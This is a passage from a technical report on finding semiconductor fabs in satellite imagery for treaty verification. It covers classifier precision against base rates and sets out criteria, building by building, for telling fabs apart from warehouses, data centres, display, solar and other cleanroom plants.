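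Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, repeated the search with a newer network that had been 99.4 per cent accurate in tests on its training data. In the search area it flagged 354 places, including all 16 known missile sites, so its precision was 4.5 per cent. The tests had used four ordinary images for every missile site, but almost every image in the search was ordinary. Cannaday and colleagues calculate that a detector that is 99 per cent accurate could make 88,000 errors in 10,000 square kilometres of half-metre images.

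To shorten the list, they trained further networks to find launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles, and counted these objects near each candidate. The best version that kept all 16 real sites flagged 55 places, a precision of 29 per cent. Another version missed one real site but flagged only 26 places, raising precision to 58 per cent. A search for fabs could count gas columns and cooling towers in the same way.

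These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried more than 200 combinations and picked the one that scored best on the same 16 sites. Sixteen sites are also too few to show that the method would find every missile site, since one that finds only 83 per cent of them would still find all 16 about once in 20 attempts. And missile sites are easier to recognise than fabs because many have launch pads arranged in a ring.

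### Why a good classifier still produces a long list

Fabs are rare, so even a small rate of false alarms can swamp the real finds. Suppose a country puts up 20,000 large industrial buildings during the period of the search, and 100 of them are fabs. A classifier flags 95 per cent of the fabs, and also 5 per cent of the other buildings. Precision is

P = rF / (rF + aN)

where F is the number of fabs, N the number of other buildings, r the recall and a the false-alarm rate. The classifier flags 95 fabs and 5 per cent of 19,900 other buildings, which is 995. Precision is 95 divided by 1,090, or 8.7 per cent.

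| False-alarm rate | Other buildings flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 995 | 8.7% |
| 1% | 199 | 32% |
| 0.5% | about 100 | 49% |
| 0.1% | about 20 | 83% |

To reach a precision of 50 per cent, meaning that half the buildings it flags are fabs, the classifier needs a false-alarm rate just under 0.5 per cent. Even if it raised no false alarms in testing, researchers would need to try it on about 600 ordinary industrial buildings to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 0.5 per cent.

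Raising recall barely improves precision. A classifier that found all 100 fabs with the same 5 per cent false-alarm rate would have a precision of 9.1 per cent. The perfect score that Koopmanschap and Barten cite for large data centres measures recall, so it doesn't indicate how many other buildings an inspector would have to check.

Under a treaty, precision could be far lower than 8.7 per cent, because the inspectorate would already know about the declared fabs and could remove them from the list of flagged sites. If 99 of the 100 fabs were declared, the remaining list would contain about 995 ordinary buildings and, with 95 per cent probability, the one undeclared fab. Each site on it would then have about one chance in a thousand of being that fab.

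A list that long is still useful to image analysts, since one analyst spending 15 minutes per site could go through 1,090 sites in about seven working weeks. It would be useless for choosing where to send short-notice inspections, so the sharper images and human review have to remove nearly all the false alarms before inspectors could use it.

If the reviewers keep 90 per cent of the fabs and 5 per cent of the other buildings, about 86 fabs and 50 other buildings remain in the original example. Precision rises to 63 per cent, but recall drops from 95 to 85.5 per cent. This calculation also assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. In practice, both may misidentify a display factory with tanks and a large closed building as a fab.

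### Too few fabs to learn from

There are somewhere from the high hundreds to the low thousands of known fabs in the world, depending on whether one counts old, closed and very small plants. VerWey's dataset had about 635. By comparison, *CAFOSat* (2026), a dataset for finding intensive livestock farms in the United States, started from 4,513 verified locations and contains 39,212 image patches.

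Researchers could collect many images of each fab in different seasons and stages of construction. This would train a classifier to handle snow and scaffolding, but it wouldn't add new designs. TSMC's "copy exact" rule further reduces the variety of designs. If one TSMC fab is in the training data and a nearly identical one is in the test set, the classifier can score well by recognising the company's style.

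Known fabs also cluster in a few countries, and classifiers often do worse in unfamiliar places. In one of Mondal and colleagues' comparisons, a model scored 84.5 per cent when its training data included the test country and 68.2 per cent when it did not. *CAFOSat* guards against a similar problem by keeping some American states out of the training data. A fair test for fabs would hold back entire countries and companies.

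An undeclared fab might differ from all the public ones. Its builder could use an old warehouse, leave out the tall gas columns or choose a smaller and older design. A classifier trained on Micron, Intel and TSMC campuses might then miss the plants an inspectorate most needs to find.

The other buildings in the training data matter just as much. For the missile search, the Missouri researchers took their ordinary images from places five kilometres north, south, east and west of each missile site. The same method for fabs would yield many images of fields and houses, which a classifier could separate from fabs by roof size alone. The classifier needs to train on warehouses, data centres, display factories and solar-cell plants, with labels that someone has checked.

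### How Epoch AI finds data centres

The research group Epoch AI maintains a public database of large AI data centres, with detailed satellite images of many of them. Most of the leads come from text, although 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* presents the work as a hunt. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts as its sources for discovering sites. The group then uses satellite images and building permits to help locate the sites and estimate their size.

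The text can narrow the search to a single county. After The New York Times alerted Epoch AI to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, the researchers learned that some were in Madison County. In images of the county, they noticed a large area of cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. Images sometimes also reveal sites that nobody was looking for. While looking for a Meta data centre in an Ohio business park, the team found others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

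Coverage has grown quickly. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that at its launch in November 2025, the database had 13 American sites with about 15 per cent of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 per cent of deployed capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. This figure measures computing capacity rather than the number of sites, and Epoch AI deliberately gives priority to the largest ones, so it isn't the recall of a satellite search. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may never hear of some obscure data centres.

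A builder hiding a fab would try to suppress the announcements and permits this method depends on. Epoch AI can at least estimate how much it has missed by comparing the capacity it has found with estimates of total chip sales. For fabs, the nearest equivalent would be the sales records of firms that make chip-manufacturing machines. Baker proposed monitoring those records for other reasons.

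## Ruling out warehouses, data centres and ordinary factories

Many of a classifier's false positives will probably be warehouses, factories and data centres, because these also have large, closed halls with flat roofs. The United States alone has nearly 150,000 warehouses (Kerr, Meyer and colleagues, 2024, *Air pollution impacts from warehousing in the United States*). *A dataset of logistics sites in England and Wales* (de Saxe, Ainalis and Cebon, 2024) lists 27,691 warehouses and 13,551 factories with at least 1,000 square metres of floor space. Few of these are likely to be as big as a modern fab, but size alone can't rule them out in a search that includes small or old fabs.

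### The first sorting

The analyst starts with a recent image at a resolution of half a metre or finer and classifies individual buildings rather than whole sites. The steps below are based on how each kind of building works and on published descriptions of data centres. No one appears to have tested these steps on a mixed set of real sites.

1. Set unfinished buildings aside and photograph them again later. A fab gets much of its outdoor equipment after its roof, so a bare shell can't be dismissed yet.
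2. Keep any building with gas columns, chemical tanks or rows of exhaust stacks for closer study. This comes before the exclusions because losing a real fab costs far more than studying an extra factory.
3. Dismiss a building with long rows of loading docks and a bare roof as a warehouse. Warehouses are the most common of the three and the easiest to recognise.
4. Dismiss a building with rooflights, or with parts and finished products outside, as an assembly plant. These signs show that the work indoors doesn't need a cleanroom.
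5. Dismiss a building whose outdoor equipment supplies only power and cooling as a data centre. This step comes last because data centres share the most equipment with fabs and require the sharpest images.
6. Keep whatever is left. It may still be something other than a fab.

A single missing feature is weak evidence that a site is not a fab. Mondal and colleagues digitally erased parts such as chimneys and storage tanks from 90 images of power stations, refineries and other plants. On a scale from 0 to 1, their program's score for the correct type fell by an average of 0.04 after they erased one part, 0.17 after two and 0.43 after three. A fab that gets its nitrogen by pipeline has no gas column, but it still has exhaust stacks and chemical stores.

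### Warehouses

A warehouse moves goods in and out, so loading bays take up much of its outer wall. de Saxe and colleagues counted the bays in satellite images of a sample of their sites. A Tesco distribution centre of 80,000 square metres had 174, or one for every 460 square metres. A food factory of about 15,200 square metres had four, or one for every 3,800. Their model, which estimates the number of bays from floor area, has a maximum of 120 for a warehouse and 15 for a factory. The count is only a rough guide, since six of the 36 warehouses and seven of the 39 factories they sampled were far from the trend. They also took each site's type from tax records, so their work doesn't measure how often an analyst would identify it correctly from an image.

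A fab needs few docks for its size. The CHIPS Program Office expected Micron's new fab at Boise to bring about 2,000 delivery trucks a month to the site. The average number of docks in use is

docks in use = trucks arriving per hour × hours each truck stays

If the trucks came only on 22 working days a month, ten hours a day, about nine would arrive every hour. If each stayed two hours, they would occupy 18 docks on average. They would occupy more in a busy hour, but these docks would be spread over many buildings.

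A long row of trailers backed up to the main building is the best single sign that a site is not a fab. A trailer 2.5 metres wide and 15 metres long covers about 5 by 30 pixels at a ground sample distance of half a metre, so a full row should be recognisable. Counting individual trucks may require sharper images. *Truck Traffic Monitoring with Satellite Images* (2019) used images at 0.31 metres because vehicles were difficult to identify in those from the other available satellites.

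Free 10-metre Sentinel-2 images are good enough to find a warehouse hall but not its loading docks. *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection* (2026) describes large warehouse halls as relatively easy to detect in these images, but warns that programs can confuse the roof with the paving around it, where the trailers stand.

FAS similarly says that, at data centre sites, a large building with only trucks or loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. The presence of loading docks is not enough to rule out a fab, because every building in Micron's Boise project would have them.

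### Assembly plants

An assembly plant puts together cars, appliances or machinery from parts made elsewhere. Trucks deliver the parts to docks on several sides of the building, and racks, containers or finished products often stand outside. The docks can be harder to find than those at a warehouse. De Saxe and colleagues had the most trouble with factories, whose shapes and layouts vary widely.

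Regular rows of rooflights across the main roof are the best single sign that a building isn't a fab. Daylight is useful above an assembly line, but in a fab it would fall on the fan deck. Rooflights would also let heat into a building where the temperature has to be closely controlled. A rooflight one or two metres wide spans two to four pixels at half-metre resolution, which is enough to show the rows. Confirming that they aren't vents or solar panels may take 0.3-metre resolution.

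Many assembly plants have no rooflights, and the analyst then has to look for products outside. New cars parked bumper to bumper, with no lanes between them, are distinctive at half-metre resolution. The analyst can also use them to rule out a car plant that passed the second step because its paint shop has exhaust stacks.

A large car park is much less helpful. Fabs employ thousands of people, so a full car park is evidence against a warehouse or a data centre but not against a fab. Micron's project at Boise would add about 6,000 parking spaces, and NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC AZ* (2024) describes solar panels over about 4,000 spaces at TSMC's Arizona site.

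### Data centres

A data centre's main halls have flat or gently sloping roofs, often white or another pale colour. According to FAS, backup generators usually appear as thin rectangles in evenly spaced rows close to a hall. Cooling towers stand in clusters and have large round fan openings, while chillers look like boxes or shipping containers. The generators have no visible fans on top, which helps distinguish them from the cooling equipment. FAS considers these features identifiable at half-metre resolution, although the small fans on air-cooled chillers require a resolution finer than 0.3 metres.

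Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centres from warehouses and factories by their combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. But a fab can have all three, as Micron's plans for Clay show. The cooling towers can also be similar in size. A Google building in Omaha has fans 5.5 metres across, which is within the range estimated for the openings at Clay.

Electricity demand doesn't separate fabs from data centres either. The Boise fab would use 10.2 million kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 425 megawatts. Each of TSMC's Arizona fabs would average about 119 megawatts. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that four AI buildings on a campus in Inner Mongolia can together power 286 megawatts of computing equipment, or about 72 megawatts each. A large substation therefore makes an ordinary warehouse unlikely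 but is consistent with either a fab or a data centre.

Servers in a data centre give off heat, while a fab also gives off acid, ammonia and solvent vapours. The best single sign that a building is not a fab is a finished hall with working cooling equipment and no rows of exhaust stacks on its roof. Checking for stacks requires a ground sample distance of about 0.3 metres, because most of the process stacks planned at Clay are only about a metre wide. An enclosure could hide the stacks, so the analyst should also check for gas columns and chemical stores.

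The cooling has to be working because a hall still being fitted out might get its stacks later. At the Inner Mongolia campus, Cottier and Bye saw what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another image, several fans had coloured "ghosts", a sign that the blades were turning. Many satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving blade can appear in several places.

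Some data centres lack the usual signs, so an analyst might label them warehouses. Amazon's standard halls have no obvious cooling fans outside, and substations in China are often inside rectangular buildings. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts. Neither mistake would matter much in a search for fabs, as long as the building isn't a fab.

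### A warehouse and a fab of similar size

The property company Prologis advertised a warehouse of about 100,000 square metres, available from April 2026, 10 miles from the ports of Newark and Elizabeth in New Jersey. Its footprint is about nine-tenths that of Micron's Boise fab. The figures below come from the warehouse's listing and the fab's environmental assessment, except where marked as estimates. They indicate what an analyst should expect to see, but were not measured in images.

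| Feature | Prologis warehouse | Micron's Boise fab | Ground sample distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footprint | About 100,000 m² | 111,500 m² | 10 m |
| Height | 12.2 m clear inside; about 14 m outside (estimate) | 49 m | 10 m, from a winter shadow |
| Columns, during construction | About 290 (estimate) | About 1,500 in the subfab (estimate) | 0.3–0.5 m |
| Trucks | 381 trailer spaces | 2,000 deliveries a month to the whole project | 0.5 m |
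| Car parking | 392 spaces | About 6,000 new spaces | 0.5 m |
| Gas plant | None expected | Two columns, each 56 m tall | 3 m, from shadows |
| Chemical and gas store | None expected | 40,900 m² | 10 m to see; 0.3 m to identify |
| Heating, cooling and backup power | Small units | 37,200 m² utility plant | 0.5 m |
| Water treatment | None expected | 31,600 m², plus tanks and a basin | 1 m for the basin |

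The outlines barely help distinguish the warehouse from the fab. If both buildings were square, their sides would differ by about 18 metres, less than two Sentinel-2 pixels. Their shadows differ much more. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, the warehouse's shadow would be about 24 metres long and the fab's about 85 metres.

In half-metre imagery, the trailer parking area would be the clearest sign of the warehouse. A row of 381 trailers parked side by side at 3.7-metre intervals would be 1.4 kilometres long. The fab would stand out by its separate chemical store, utility plant and water treatment facility, which together would cover almost as much ground as the fab itself.

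Images taken during construction would also distinguish the warehouse from the fab. The warehouse's columns are 17.7 metres apart in one direction and 19.2 metres apart in the other. The fab's columns would be much closer together if Micron used the spacing in Brownjohn's design example.

Height would be a weaker clue with some other warehouses. Amazon's warehouse in Clay, the town where Micron is building its New York fabs, has four floors and a mezzanine above the ground floor. Warehouse Automation's *Amazon is Now Going Vertical to Ship Millions of Little Things* gives its footprint as 820,000 square feet (76,200 square metres) and its total floor area as 3.8 million square feet. An analyst could still identify it as a warehouse by its nearly 100 loading docks, but they are all at the rear, so every side of the building would need checking.

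### Cases that break the sequence

A fab can look like an empty warehouse for a long time. TSMC began building its second Arizona fab in February 2022 and expected volume production in 2028, according to NIST. For part of those six years, an image could show a large closed building with little equipment around it. A new warehouse without a tenant may have no trailers, but it should already have paved truck courts along its docks. Older images, taken before the building was enclosed, may also show its columns. If neither clue is available, the building has to stay on the list of possible fabs.

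A fab's own warehouse can mislead an analyst who classifies a site as a whole instead of building by building. The warehouse planned at Boise covers 22,300 square metres, a fifth of the fab's footprint. Its docks and trailers would be good evidence that the building is a warehouse, but they wouldn't rule out a fab next to it. In Arizona, TSMC's first two fabs share a warehouse, so one of them may have no storage building next to it.

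Water treatment can make a data centre look more like a fab. Evaporative cooling leaves salts in the water, and an operator may treat it with chemicals before using it again. The analyst may then see tanks or basins beside the halls, so the second step would keep the site for closer study. Large data centres have little need for gas columns or separate acid and solvent exhausts, so these are better evidence of a fab than the water plant.

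Old buildings can also change use. Colossus, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI set up in Memphis, occupies a former Electrolux factory. FAS reproduces an April 2023 image on which the local utility marked an existing 8-megawatt substation and the site of a future 150-megawatt one. By October 2025, three substations, a dozen gas turbines and two kinds of cooling equipment were visible around the building. The utility had expected the power supply to reach 300 megawatts that autumn.

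To catch a warehouse that is later converted into a small fab, analysts would have to record the date of the image they used to rule out each building and keep checking the ground around it.

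## Separating fabs from display, solar and other cleanroom plants

Factories that make flat-panel displays or solar cells would pass most of the tests that rule out a warehouse or a data centre. Like fabs, they grow and etch thin films, so they have closed halls, gas tanks, chemical stores and exhaust stacks. The analyst has to separate them from fabs by differences of degree, such as building height or floor stiffness, and by signs of the product itself.

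China's national design codes cover each of these industries separately, and their contents lists show what a designer has to provide for. The overlap between the lists shows which types of plant are most likely to be confused. However, the lists give no sizes, and a missing heading doesn't prove that a plant can do without something.

### Display plants

A display plant builds millions of thin-film transistors on a sheet of glass. Each is a tiny switch that controls one coloured dot on the screen. The plant makes them by repeating deposition, lithography and etching, as a fab does. *Facility Planning for TFT-LCD Array Fab*, a paper on designing such plants, divides liquid crystal display production into four stages. The array stage produces the transistors, and the colour filter stage produces a second sheet with red, green and blue dots. The cell stage joins the two sheets with liquid crystal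 between them, and the module stage adds lighting and electronics. The array stage most resembles chipmaking, while the module stage is ordinary assembly and can happen elsewhere.

Display plants use almost all the same supplies as chip fabs. The Chinese design code for LCD plants, the Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development's *GB 51136-2015 薄膜晶体管液晶显示器工厂设计规范* (2015), covers bulk gases, special process gases, waste gas, pure water, wastewater, and the storage and delivery of chemicals. It also has a vibration standard and a section on machine pedestals, so a stiff, heavily supported floor under construction doesn't prove that a plant will make chips.

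A display plant's vibration limit should be looser than a fab's, though. Display transistors have details a few micrometres across, which suits the VC-B grade, and VC-B allows eight times the floor velocity of VC-E. Vibration in a simple beam rises with the fifth power of its span, so a display plant could space its columns about 1.5 times (the fifth root of 8) as far apart as a VC-E fab with the same beams. If the fab's columns were 9 metres apart, the display plant's could be nearly 14 metres apart, a difference of nine pixels at half-metre resolution. But a designer could instead keep the columns close together and use less concrete, and nobody appears to have compared the spacing in real plants.

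Display plants differ from fabs most clearly in the size of the glass they process. The Chinese display maker BOE has a Generation 10.5 plant in Hefei ("generation" refers to the size of the sheet). CEEDI (2021), the engineering company whose subsidiary designed the plant, gives the sheet size as 3,370 by 2,940 millimetres and the planned output as 90,000 sheets a month, but gives no dimensions for the building. Each sheet has an area of 9.9 square metres, the same as 140 wafers of 300 millimetres. At the planned rate, the plant would process about 892,000 square metres of glass a month, 126 times the wafer area processed by a fab making 100,000 such wafers a month. Its capacity had reached 120,000 sheets a month by 2021, according to Yicai Global's *China's BOE to Spend USD583.7 Million to Expand 10.5-Gen LCD Panel Output*.

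A sheet of glass goes through the patterning cycle far fewer times than a wafer, so a display plant does not have to be 126 times as big as a semiconductor fab. It still needs a lot of room, because a robot rotating a Generation 10.5 sheet horizontally sweeps a circle 4.5 metres across, and every process chamber has to be larger than the sheet. A Generation 10.5 plant should therefore be among the largest cleanroom buildings anywhere. However, an analyst can't identify display plants by size alone, since Micron's Boise fab will also be enormous and plants for smaller glass can be much smaller.

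Height is no better for telling display plants from fabs. CEEDI also published an environmental report on a Beijing display plant that uses smaller glass, and it lists a boiler stack 48 metres tall. The stack meets a rule that it must rise at least 3 metres above any building within 200 metres, so the buildings around it can be up to 45 metres tall. Micron's fabs at Clay would be almost the same height, at 45.1 metres. The main display building may be lower than the limit, but the stack height is no reason to expect a low building. The report also lists exhaust stacks on the wastewater and pure-water plants, and discharge limits for fluoride and ammonia, all of which have counterparts at a fab.

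Construction time doesn't distinguish display plants from fabs either. TCL CSOT, another Chinese display maker, broke ground on its t8 plant in Guangzhou in October 2025. Zheng (2025), in *TCL China Star Breaks Ground*, reports that construction is expected to take 24 months. The recent Chinese fabs in VerWey's data took about 22 months from the start of construction to production.

### The glass factory next door

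The best sign of a very large display plant may be a glass factory next to it. Information Display's *Gen-10 Fabs Will Create Upheaval in the Display Market* says it is largely accepted that Generation 10 plants need a glass factory on the same site. The American glassmaker Corning has built one beside each of BOE's two Generation 10.5 plants. Corning (2018) announced the factory in Hefei, and the company held an opening ceremony in 2021 for the one in Wuhan, which delivers sheets directly to BOE. The glass is probably made on site because the sheets are hard to transport. Even the shorter side of a sheet is 2.94 metres, and an ordinary shipping container is only about 2.4 metres high inside.

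A glass factory melts its raw materials in furnaces that run continuously, so it should have tall flue stacks and silos, which a fab doesn't need. The ministry's design standard for display-glass plants covers the treatment of furnace flue gas and waste glass. An analyst might mistake the building for a second production hall or a large utility plant, and would need the silos and flue stacks to tell the difference.

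A site with no glass factory nearby could still be a display plant rather than a fab. TCL CSOT says the t8 display plant will use sheets of 2,290 by 2,620 millimetres, and plants that use smaller glass can have it delivered by truck. A solar panel factory might also have a glassmaker nearby.

### Solar cell factories

A silicon solar cell is made from a wafer but has no fine circuit. Machines etch the wafer's surface, drive in an impurity to create an electrical junction, coat the front with silicon nitride, and print thin metal lines to collect the current. The coating step typically uses silane and ammonia. Etching gives off acid and alkaline vapours, and the printing paste gives off solvent as it dries. The factory therefore needs scrubbers, solvent treatment and a way to burn leftover silane, the same basic systems as at Clay.

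The Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development's code for silicon solar cell factories, *GB 50704-2011 硅太阳能电池工厂设计规范* (2011), has sections on special gases, bulk gases, pure water and chemical delivery. It also defines separate terms for acid or alkali exhaust, organic exhaust and process tail gas. Unlike the display code, it has no section on vibration. This makes sense because the printed lines are tens of micrometres wide, so an ordinary concrete slab should be still enough.

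Cell factories also need less filtered air than fabs. They can move wafers on belts along straight production lines at ground level, with no subfab below and no fan deck above, so a long, low hall suits them. A Canary Media photograph from inside the Qcells factory in Cartersville, Georgia, shows a concrete floor under a corrugated roof. If such a hall is 12 metres tall, it casts a 21-metre shadow when the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, about a quarter as long as the Boise fab's shadow.

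The floor area a solar factory needs depends on what it makes. Suniva, an American cell maker, plans to build a 620,000-square-foot factory in Laurens, South Carolina, according to Electrek's *A big US solar cell factory is coming to South Carolina* (2026). The table compares this plant with figures from First Solar, which makes thin-film panels in Louisiana, and from SEG Solar (2026), which plans to assemble panels in Houston. Gigawatts (GW) here measure the combined peak power of the cells or panels produced in a year.

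| Factory | Product | Floor area, m² | Yearly capacity, GW | Area per GW, m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suniva, South Carolina | Silicon cells | 57,600 | 4.5 | 12,800 |
| SEG Solar, Texas | Assembled panels | 46,500 | 4 | 11,600 |
| First Solar, Louisiana | Thin-film panels, start to finish | 223,000 | 3.5 | 63,700 |

The ratio could help an inspector check a declared factory. If an owner announced 4.5 GW of cells and put up a building five times the size of Suniva's, the inspector would want to know what the extra space was for. But a high ratio can have an innocent explanation. First Solar's is five times larger because the company carries out the whole process in one facility. The ratio also barely differs between cell production, which needs process gases and scrubbers, and panel assembly, which mostly doesn't.

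Thin-film solar plants, which deposit the light-absorbing layers directly on glass or another base, also complicate the rule about vibration. The Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development's design standard for these plants, *GB 51370-2019 薄膜太阳能电池工厂设计标准* (2019), has a section on micro-vibration. A stiff floor in a declared solar factory is therefore odd only if the factory makes silicon cells.

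Solar factories will be common false alarms in some countries. The United States had 3.2 GW of working cell capacity in mid-2026 and another 25 GW under construction, according to industry figures in TaiyangNews' *ES Foundry Expands US Solar Cell Capacity To 3 GW*. At Suniva's ratio, the new capacity would need about 320,000 square metres of floor, or between five and six factories the size of Suniva's. A builder could also hide a small fab inside a declared solar cell factory, which would explain the silane tanks, scrubbers and acid deliveries. An inspector would then have to find the stiff floor or the extra air handling, both of which might be indoors.

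### What the trucks carry

A rough calculation suggests that truck traffic can distinguish only one of these types of plant from a fab, even though displays and solar panels are much bigger than chips. The table gives the weight of the main material or product that each plant handles in a month, and the number of 20-tonne trucks needed to move it once. It assumes 0.5-millimetre glass with two sheets per display, solar cells 0.13 millimetres thick that convert 24 per cent of sunlight, and finished panels that, per square metre, weigh 11 kilograms and produce 225 watts.

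| Plant | Area handled a month, m² | Weight, tonnes | Truckloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab, 100,000 wafers | 7,100 | 13 | 1 |
| Suniva, cells | 1.56 million | 470 | 24 |
| BOE Hefei, glass at planned output | 1.78 million | 2,200 | 110 |
| SEG Solar, finished panels | 1.48 million | 16,000 | 800 |

Micron's Boise project would receive about 2,000 deliveries a month of chemicals, gases and spare parts, and almost no wafers. BOE's glass would add only a few trucks a day to similar traffic, and with a glass factory next door it might not travel by road at all. A plant that assembles solar panels, however, should keep a row of docks busy with its 800 outgoing loads and its incoming glass and aluminium frames, so an analyst can probably treat it like the assembly plants already ruled out.

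### Packaging, LEDs, materials, batteries and medicines

Packaging plants are hard to tell apart from fabs because they belong to the same industry and sometimes share a campus with one. The Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development's code for packaging and testing plants, *GB 51122-2015 集成电路封装测试厂设计规范*, has sections on bulk gases, process exhaust, pure water and wastewater, but none on special gases or vibration. A packaging plant should therefore have a nitrogen supply but fewer exhaust stacks and smaller toxic gas stores than a fab. However, the code dates from 2015, and advanced packaging now uses lithography and metal plating to put fine wiring on whole wafers before cutting them up. A plant that does this would need more of a fab's equipment than the code's contents list implies.

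A plant that makes power chips on wafers is a fab. These chips switch large currents in cars and chargers. The plant may use silicon carbide or gallium nitride instead of plain silicon, and its wafers are often smaller, so the building can be smaller too. If an agreement covers only advanced processors, the analyst needs to know that the plant makes power chips, but little outside the building would reveal this.

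LED plants grow layers of gallium nitride on small wafers in hot reactors fed with ammonia and hydrogen, so they should have large supplies of both gases for their size and plenty of equipment for treating ammonia. The patterns on an LED are coarse, so the production floor can be simpler than a chip fab's. An LED plant and a small fab making gallium nitride power chips are probably too similar to tell apart in an image.

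Makers of blank silicon wafers melt purified silicon, slowly pull a single crystal from it, then saw the crystal into discs and polish them. The pulling machines are tall and use a lot of argon, and sawing and polishing produce wastewater full of fine silicon. The plant needs acids and clean rooms for the last steps, but it doesn't repeatedly deposit and pattern films, so it should have fewer kinds of exhaust than a fab.

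The purified silicon comes from a polysilicon works, which is easier to recognise because its main process is outdoors. The Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development's *GB 51034-2014 多晶硅工厂设计规范* (2014) covers the synthesis of trichlorosilane, a liquid compound of silicon, its purification, and its reaction with hydrogen to deposit solid silicon. It also covers nitrogen and hydrogen stations and steam and hot-oil systems. Purification generally means distillation, so the site should have many tall columns joined by pipes. An analyst who took every column for air separation could mistake the site for a fab with an unusually large gas supply, but it would have no single large closed building at its centre.

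Battery factories keep some rooms very dry rather than very clean. They coat long strips of metal foil and run them through drying ovens, so they need long halls and solvent-recovery equipment. They use little silane or other special gas, and their products are heavy. Pharmaceutical plants also have cleanrooms, often many small ones with separate air supplies, so their roofs can be crowded with air handlers and vents. These plants should need much less bulk nitrogen than a large fab.

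### The plants side by side

In the table, D marks an entry based on a document about a real plant or on a design code, I marks an engineering inference, and U marks a plausible guess unsupported by any document or calculation. Even the entries marked D haven't been tested as ways of sorting images. A range from a few plants is weak evidence about the rest of an industry.

| Plant | Plan size | Height | Floor | Gas supply | Exhaust | Chemical storage | Water plant | Traffic |
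|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large modern fab | 40,600–111,500 m² per building (D) | About 40–49 m (D) | Waffle slab (D) | Gas yard or supplier's plot (D) | Rows of roof stacks (D) | Separate hazardous stores (D) | Large; treats fluoride (D) | Many deliveries (D), light product (I) |
| Display, Generation 10.5 | Very large (I) | Similar to a fab (U) | Vibration limits (D), looser than a fab's (I) | Bulk and special gases (D) | Similar to a fab (I) | Stores and delivery systems (D) | Pure water and waste treatment (D) | Glass from next door (D) |
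| Silicon solar cell | 57,600 m² for 4.5 GW (D) | About 8–15 m (I) | Ordinary slab (I) | Bulk and special gases (D) | Acid, alkali and organic (D) | Smaller than a fab's (U) | Pure water and waste treatment (D) | Light product (I) |
| Thin-film solar | 223,000 m² for 3.5 GW (D) | Low (I) | Some vibration control (D) | Bulk and special gases (D) | Treated waste gas (D) | Smaller than a fab's (U) | Pure water (D) | Heavy glass panels (I) |
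| Chip packaging | Varies widely (U) | Several storeys at most (U) | Ordinary (I) | Bulk gases (D) | Fewer stacks than a fab (I) | Small (I) | Pure water and waste treatment (D) | Light product (I) |
| LED | Smaller than a large fab (U) | Low (U) | Ordinary, stiffened in places (I) | Ammonia, hydrogen and nitrogen (I) | Much ammonia (I) | Small (U) | Small (U) | Light product (I) |
| Silicon wafer | Medium to large (U) | Tall hall for crystal pulling (I) | Stiff only for precise work (I) | Argon (I) | Mainly acid (I) | Acid tanks (I) | Removes fine silicon (I) | Modest (I) |
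| Polysilicon | Spread over many structures (I) | Tall outdoor columns (I) | Ordinary (I) | Hydrogen and nitrogen stations (D) | Chlorine compounds (I) | Chlorosilane tanks (I) | Waste treatment (D) | Modest (U) |
| Battery | Very long halls (I) | Low to medium (I) | Ordinary (I) | Little special gas (I) | Solvent recovery (I) | Solvent tanks (I) | Small (U) | Heavy product (I) |
| Pharmaceutical | Often small (U) | Varies (U) | Ordinary (I) | Small tanks (I) | Many room vents (I) | Solvents (I) | Purified water (I) | Light product (U) |

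The table has no row for power-chip plants because they are fabs, but a small one may fit the LED row better than the first row. Display plants are still the hardest to exclude because, apart from the glass, almost every difference between them and fabs is an inference about size or stiffness.

### Checking three named sites against their documents

SMIC, a Chinese contract chipmaker, is building a fab campus at Lingang, near Shanghai, and an official site plan indicates what a satellite image should show. The Lingang Special Area Administration published the fourth revision of the plan in April 2026. It covers 595,057 square metres of land and includes four production buildings (P1 to P4), two utility centres, two substations and two generator stations. The tallest building is planned to be 44.7 metres high.

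Corner coordinates on the plan outline two nearly square buildings, one 192 by 211 metres and the other 222 by 221. They are most likely P3 and P4. At 10 metres per pixel, the smaller one is about 19 by 21 pixels. Charlton's range for a fab's length was 1.8 to 3 times its width, so filtering by that range would exclude both buildings. They cover about 40,600 and 49,000 square metres, each less than half the area of Micron's fab at Boise.

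Sharper images should show the features that point to a fab. The plan marks two areas of exhaust equipment on the roof, a liquid nitrogen tank, a plot for a bulk gas station, and pipe bridges numbered up to 22. A separate parcel holds the stores for dangerous goods, and its buildings would cover about 9,500 square metres. Clay, which also has four fabs, has roughly 195,000 square metres of hazardous materials buildings. SMIC may keep some chemicals in other buildings, and the two projects may divide their storage differently. Even so, a program trained on Clay to look for very large chemical stores would do badly at Lingang.

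The traffic areas are small. The revision cuts the lorry spaces in the new part of the campus from 15 to 10. The whole site would have 3,245 car spaces. The plan also includes bus stops and a coach pick-up point, so a half-empty car park might mean only that people came by bus.

The same revision shows a risk in estimating capacity from overhead images. The new buildings cover 4 per cent less ground than in the previous version but have 27 per cent more floor area. All of the growth is underground, where the area rises from 10,854 to 141,145 square metres, so the finished outline would suggest that the project had shrunk. An inspectorate that used roof area to estimate the maximum floor area would have missed the basements. The plan doesn't specify what they are for, and they may hold pumps and pipes rather than more production.

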